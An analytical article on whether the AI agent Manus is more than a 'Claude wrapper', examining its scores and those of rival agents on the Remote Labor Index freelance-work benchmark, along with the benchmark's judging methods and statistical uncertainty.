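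In 2025, Caiwei Chen was present to explain what she meant by outdoor space, and Ball didn't give Manus his card details. When an incoming email starts a task, the user may not be there to clarify it, and an agent with a wallet can spend money because of a misunderstanding. A useful test of Manus 2.0 would therefore run many such tasks several times each, without help, and count how often the user would have wanted to step in.

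## How Manus did on real freelance projects

Soon after Manus launched, people began to argue about how much of it was Butterfly Effect's own work. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that some prominent AI observers dismissed it as a "Claude wrapper", a layer of software around Anthropic's model, plus a fancy marketing campaign. Ball thought Manus was a real advance in product building.

The critics had a good case. Butterfly Effect hadn't trained the main model, and Ball himself saw no technical breakthrough in Manus, only open-source scaffolding, careful prompts and other common methods that a rival could copy. Earlier general agents such as AutoGPT had failed because the models weren't capable enough, and the big AI companies had replaced narrower tools, such as PDF analyzers, by adding the same features to their own products. If the critics were right, Manus should do little better than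 a similar model in someone else's scaffold, and any lead should disappear once the AI companies built good agents themselves.

Ball conceded that future agents from those companies would very likely "steamroll" products like Manus. But he argued that the models of early 2025 were already good enough to do what Manus did, yet nobody he knew of had publicly done it. He called this diffusion rather than innovation, drawing on Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University scholar who argues that an invention brings prosperity only when people build it into useful products. In Ding's example, Europe led in science in the 19th century, but America made better use of the results.

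Later events gave Manus's defenders more to cite. A commentator quoted by VentureBeat noted that Manus had built up its subscription income within months without a model of its own. When Meta agreed to buy the company, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, praised the team's skill at exploring the "capability overhang" of current models, meaning things they could already do if somebody built the right software around them. Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025) reproduces his post. But sales show only that customers thought Manus worth paying for, and buyers tend to praise what they have bought, so neither the income nor the praise measures how good Manus's work is.

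### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to such a measure. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, released it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues describe how they built it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork, for an average of $41 each, and added some projects from elsewhere. They collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work.

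The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and cost a median of $200 and a mean of $633. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one public example, in which the client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The professional reported spending 60 hours on the project.

The selection makes the index harder for AI than a random sample of office work. The team left out most content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. It also left out work that requires talking to the client or that a judge can't inspect in a web browser. Much of what remains is design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modeling. An agent could therefore be useful for everything in Manus's launch video and still do badly on the index.

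Manus received the brief, the files, a list of supported file formats and an instruction not to ask questions. Early testers had corrected Manus as it worked, but here nobody did. Three judges then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether it satisfied the brief as well as the professional's did and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

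The team had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Automated judging doesn't work well either. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built in 2026 passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. But nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree about 94% of the time. The team's own checks are more reassuring. The team re-examined all the work the judges had accepted, and two of its members reviewed 50 randomly chosen projects and found no unfair rejections. With 95% confidence, that result rules out a rate of unfair rejections above 5.8%. Still, 5.8% of Manus's rejections would be about 14 projects, more than twice as many as the judges accepted.

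### The first results

Manus came first, with 2.5%.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Value of those projects | Elo score | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 | Its own |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 | OpenHands |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 | Scale AI's |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 | OpenHands |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 | Its own |
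| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 | OpenHands |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages. The paper says the team used 230 private projects for scoring, but the percentages fit 240, since six out of 230 would be 2.6%. OpenHands is an open-source scaffold in which the model works mainly by typing commands. In Scale AI's scaffold, the model looks at screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard.

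Manus passed only one more project than either Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passed six of 240, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 5%. That range includes every score in the table except Gemini's, which falls just below it. Manus's lead over Gemini, six passes to two, could also be due to chance. If the two agents passed none of the same projects, equally good agents would split the eight passes at least that unevenly about 29% of the time.

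The projects Manus passed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. They averaged $287 each, less than half the mean price of a project in the set. A client hoping to save this money would have to find the six good results among 240. The judges took an average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, so checking every result once at that speed would take about 46 hours. The judges could also compare each result with a professional's version, which a client would not have.

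Nearly every project failed, so the team also compared the agents' failed work. Judges saw two agents' work on the same project and chose which was closer to completing it. The team used these choices to calculate Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess, with the professionals' score fixed at 1,000. An agent rated d points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Manus scored 68 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so judges would be expected to prefer its work about 60% of the time, compared with 56% against Grok 4.

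Winning 60% of its comparisons with other agents is better evidence for Manus than its one extra project, though the result against any single opponent is weak evidence. The team compared each pair of agents on a median of 25 projects, so a 60% share is 15 wins to 10. Two equally good agents would split 25 projects at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. But Manus had six opponents, counting GPT-5 twice because the team ran it in two scaffolds, so it took part in about 150 comparisons. An agent would rarely win 60% of that many by luck. Manus was probably a little better than its rivals in October 2025, and all of them were far below professional standard.

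### Why the work failed

In roughly 400 evaluations, the most common fault was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of the agents' work. Another 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% included corrupted files and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. A single piece of work could have several faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

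The paper gives these figures only for all the agents together, so they don't show whether Manus failed more often because its work was ugly or because it was unfinished. The successes are also pooled, and were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues think many failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

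The length of the projects probably wasn't the main problem. The Center for AI Safety later compared newer agents' success rates with the time each project had taken a professional, and found that the agents did no worse on longer projects. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't do some tasks that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

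### A senior author at Meta

Wang, who praised the Manus team when Meta bought the company, is also one of the RLI paper's five senior authors. He was chief executive of Scale AI until June 2025, when Meta invested in Scale and recruited him, according to Fortune. The paper notes that he worked on it while at Scale. He was still Meta's chief AI officer in November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*.

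The first ranking, with Manus on top, appeared two months before Wang's new employer, Meta, agreed to buy Manus, and Scale runs the human judging. There is no sign that these ties affected the scores. The judging followed a published procedure, and a result of 2.5% would do little to promote Manus. The Decoder (2025) reported that Manus's chief executive would report to Meta's chief operating officer rather than to Wang.

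### Later versions and newer rivals

Later versions of Manus improved very little on the index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists Manus 1.5 at 2.5% (six projects), the same as the first version, and Manus 1.6 Max at 2.92% (seven projects). The index can't confirm or refute the 15% gain in quality that Butterfly Effect reported for version 1.5, because a 15% increase on six projects is less than one extra project.

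Other agents overtook Manus. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75%, and Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own Claude Cowork, reached 4.17%, or ten projects. Scores rose sharply in July 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 projects. Some reports, including Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the team could evaluate the rest.

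The testing conditions changed along with the models. In 2025 each task had a budget of up to $30, but the average piece of work cost $2.34 to produce. Brand and Burnham, who write for the research group Epoch AI, report that models in the testers' own scaffolds had one hour in total and little of the relevant software preinstalled. By July 2026 each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent also criticized each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this review and revision improved the work but didn't publish by how much.

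The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore can't all be due to better models. The July round allows a cleaner comparison because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the team had set both limits high enough that most projects wouldn't reach them, so most of the difference between 8.3% and 15.8% is probably due to the model.

Manus 2.0 isn't on the leaderboard, and no newer results for any agent seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Nobody has published a score for Manus with a 2026 model and budget.

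### What this means for the wrapper dispute

The October 2025 results support Ball's view. Manus produced most of its work for the index in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. It must have done that work with older models, yet its results were at least as good as those of the newer ones, which a mere wrapper shouldn't be able to achieve.

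But Manus ran as a finished product, while most of its rivals were models that the testers had put into scaffolds of their own. Those models had a one-hour limit and lacked some software, which may have hurt their results, so part of Manus's lead may reflect weak competition. The fairest comparison is with ChatGPT agent, a finished product from July 2025. Manus passed six projects and ChatGPT agent passed three, and their Elo scores imply that judges would prefer Manus's work about 58% of the time. A small startup had at least kept up with OpenAI, but again the difference is only three projects.

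One part of the experiment kept the model fixed. GPT-5 passed four projects in OpenHands and two in Scale AI's scaffold, but the two setups had almost identical Elo scores, which means judges would prefer the OpenHands work only about 51% of the time. Choosing OpenHands doubled the automation rate but made little difference to the quality of the work. This is a reason not to read much into Manus's own lead of one or two projects. In Princeton's tests on GAIA, however, the choice of scaffold had a very large effect.

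The 2026 results look better for Manus's critics. The leading agents now run in tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and Fable 5 passed more than five times as many projects as Manus 1.6 Max, as Ball expected when he wrote that such products would be steamrolled. But the comparison is not a fair test of Butterfly Effect's software, because Manus 1.6 Max belongs to an earlier generation and could not have used Fable 5. The improvement from adding a critic to an agent supports both sides, since it shows that the software around a model matters and that the testers could build some of it themselves.

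To settle the question, an evaluator would have to run the same model in Manus's scaffold and in a rival's, on the same projects and with the same budget. Outsiders couldn't do this in 2025 because Manus chose the models itself. With Manus Flex, customers can now choose the model and set its reasoning effort, according to the release notes on Releasebot. If Manus passed clearly more projects than the same model in Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the extra passes would be Butterfly Effect's own contribution.
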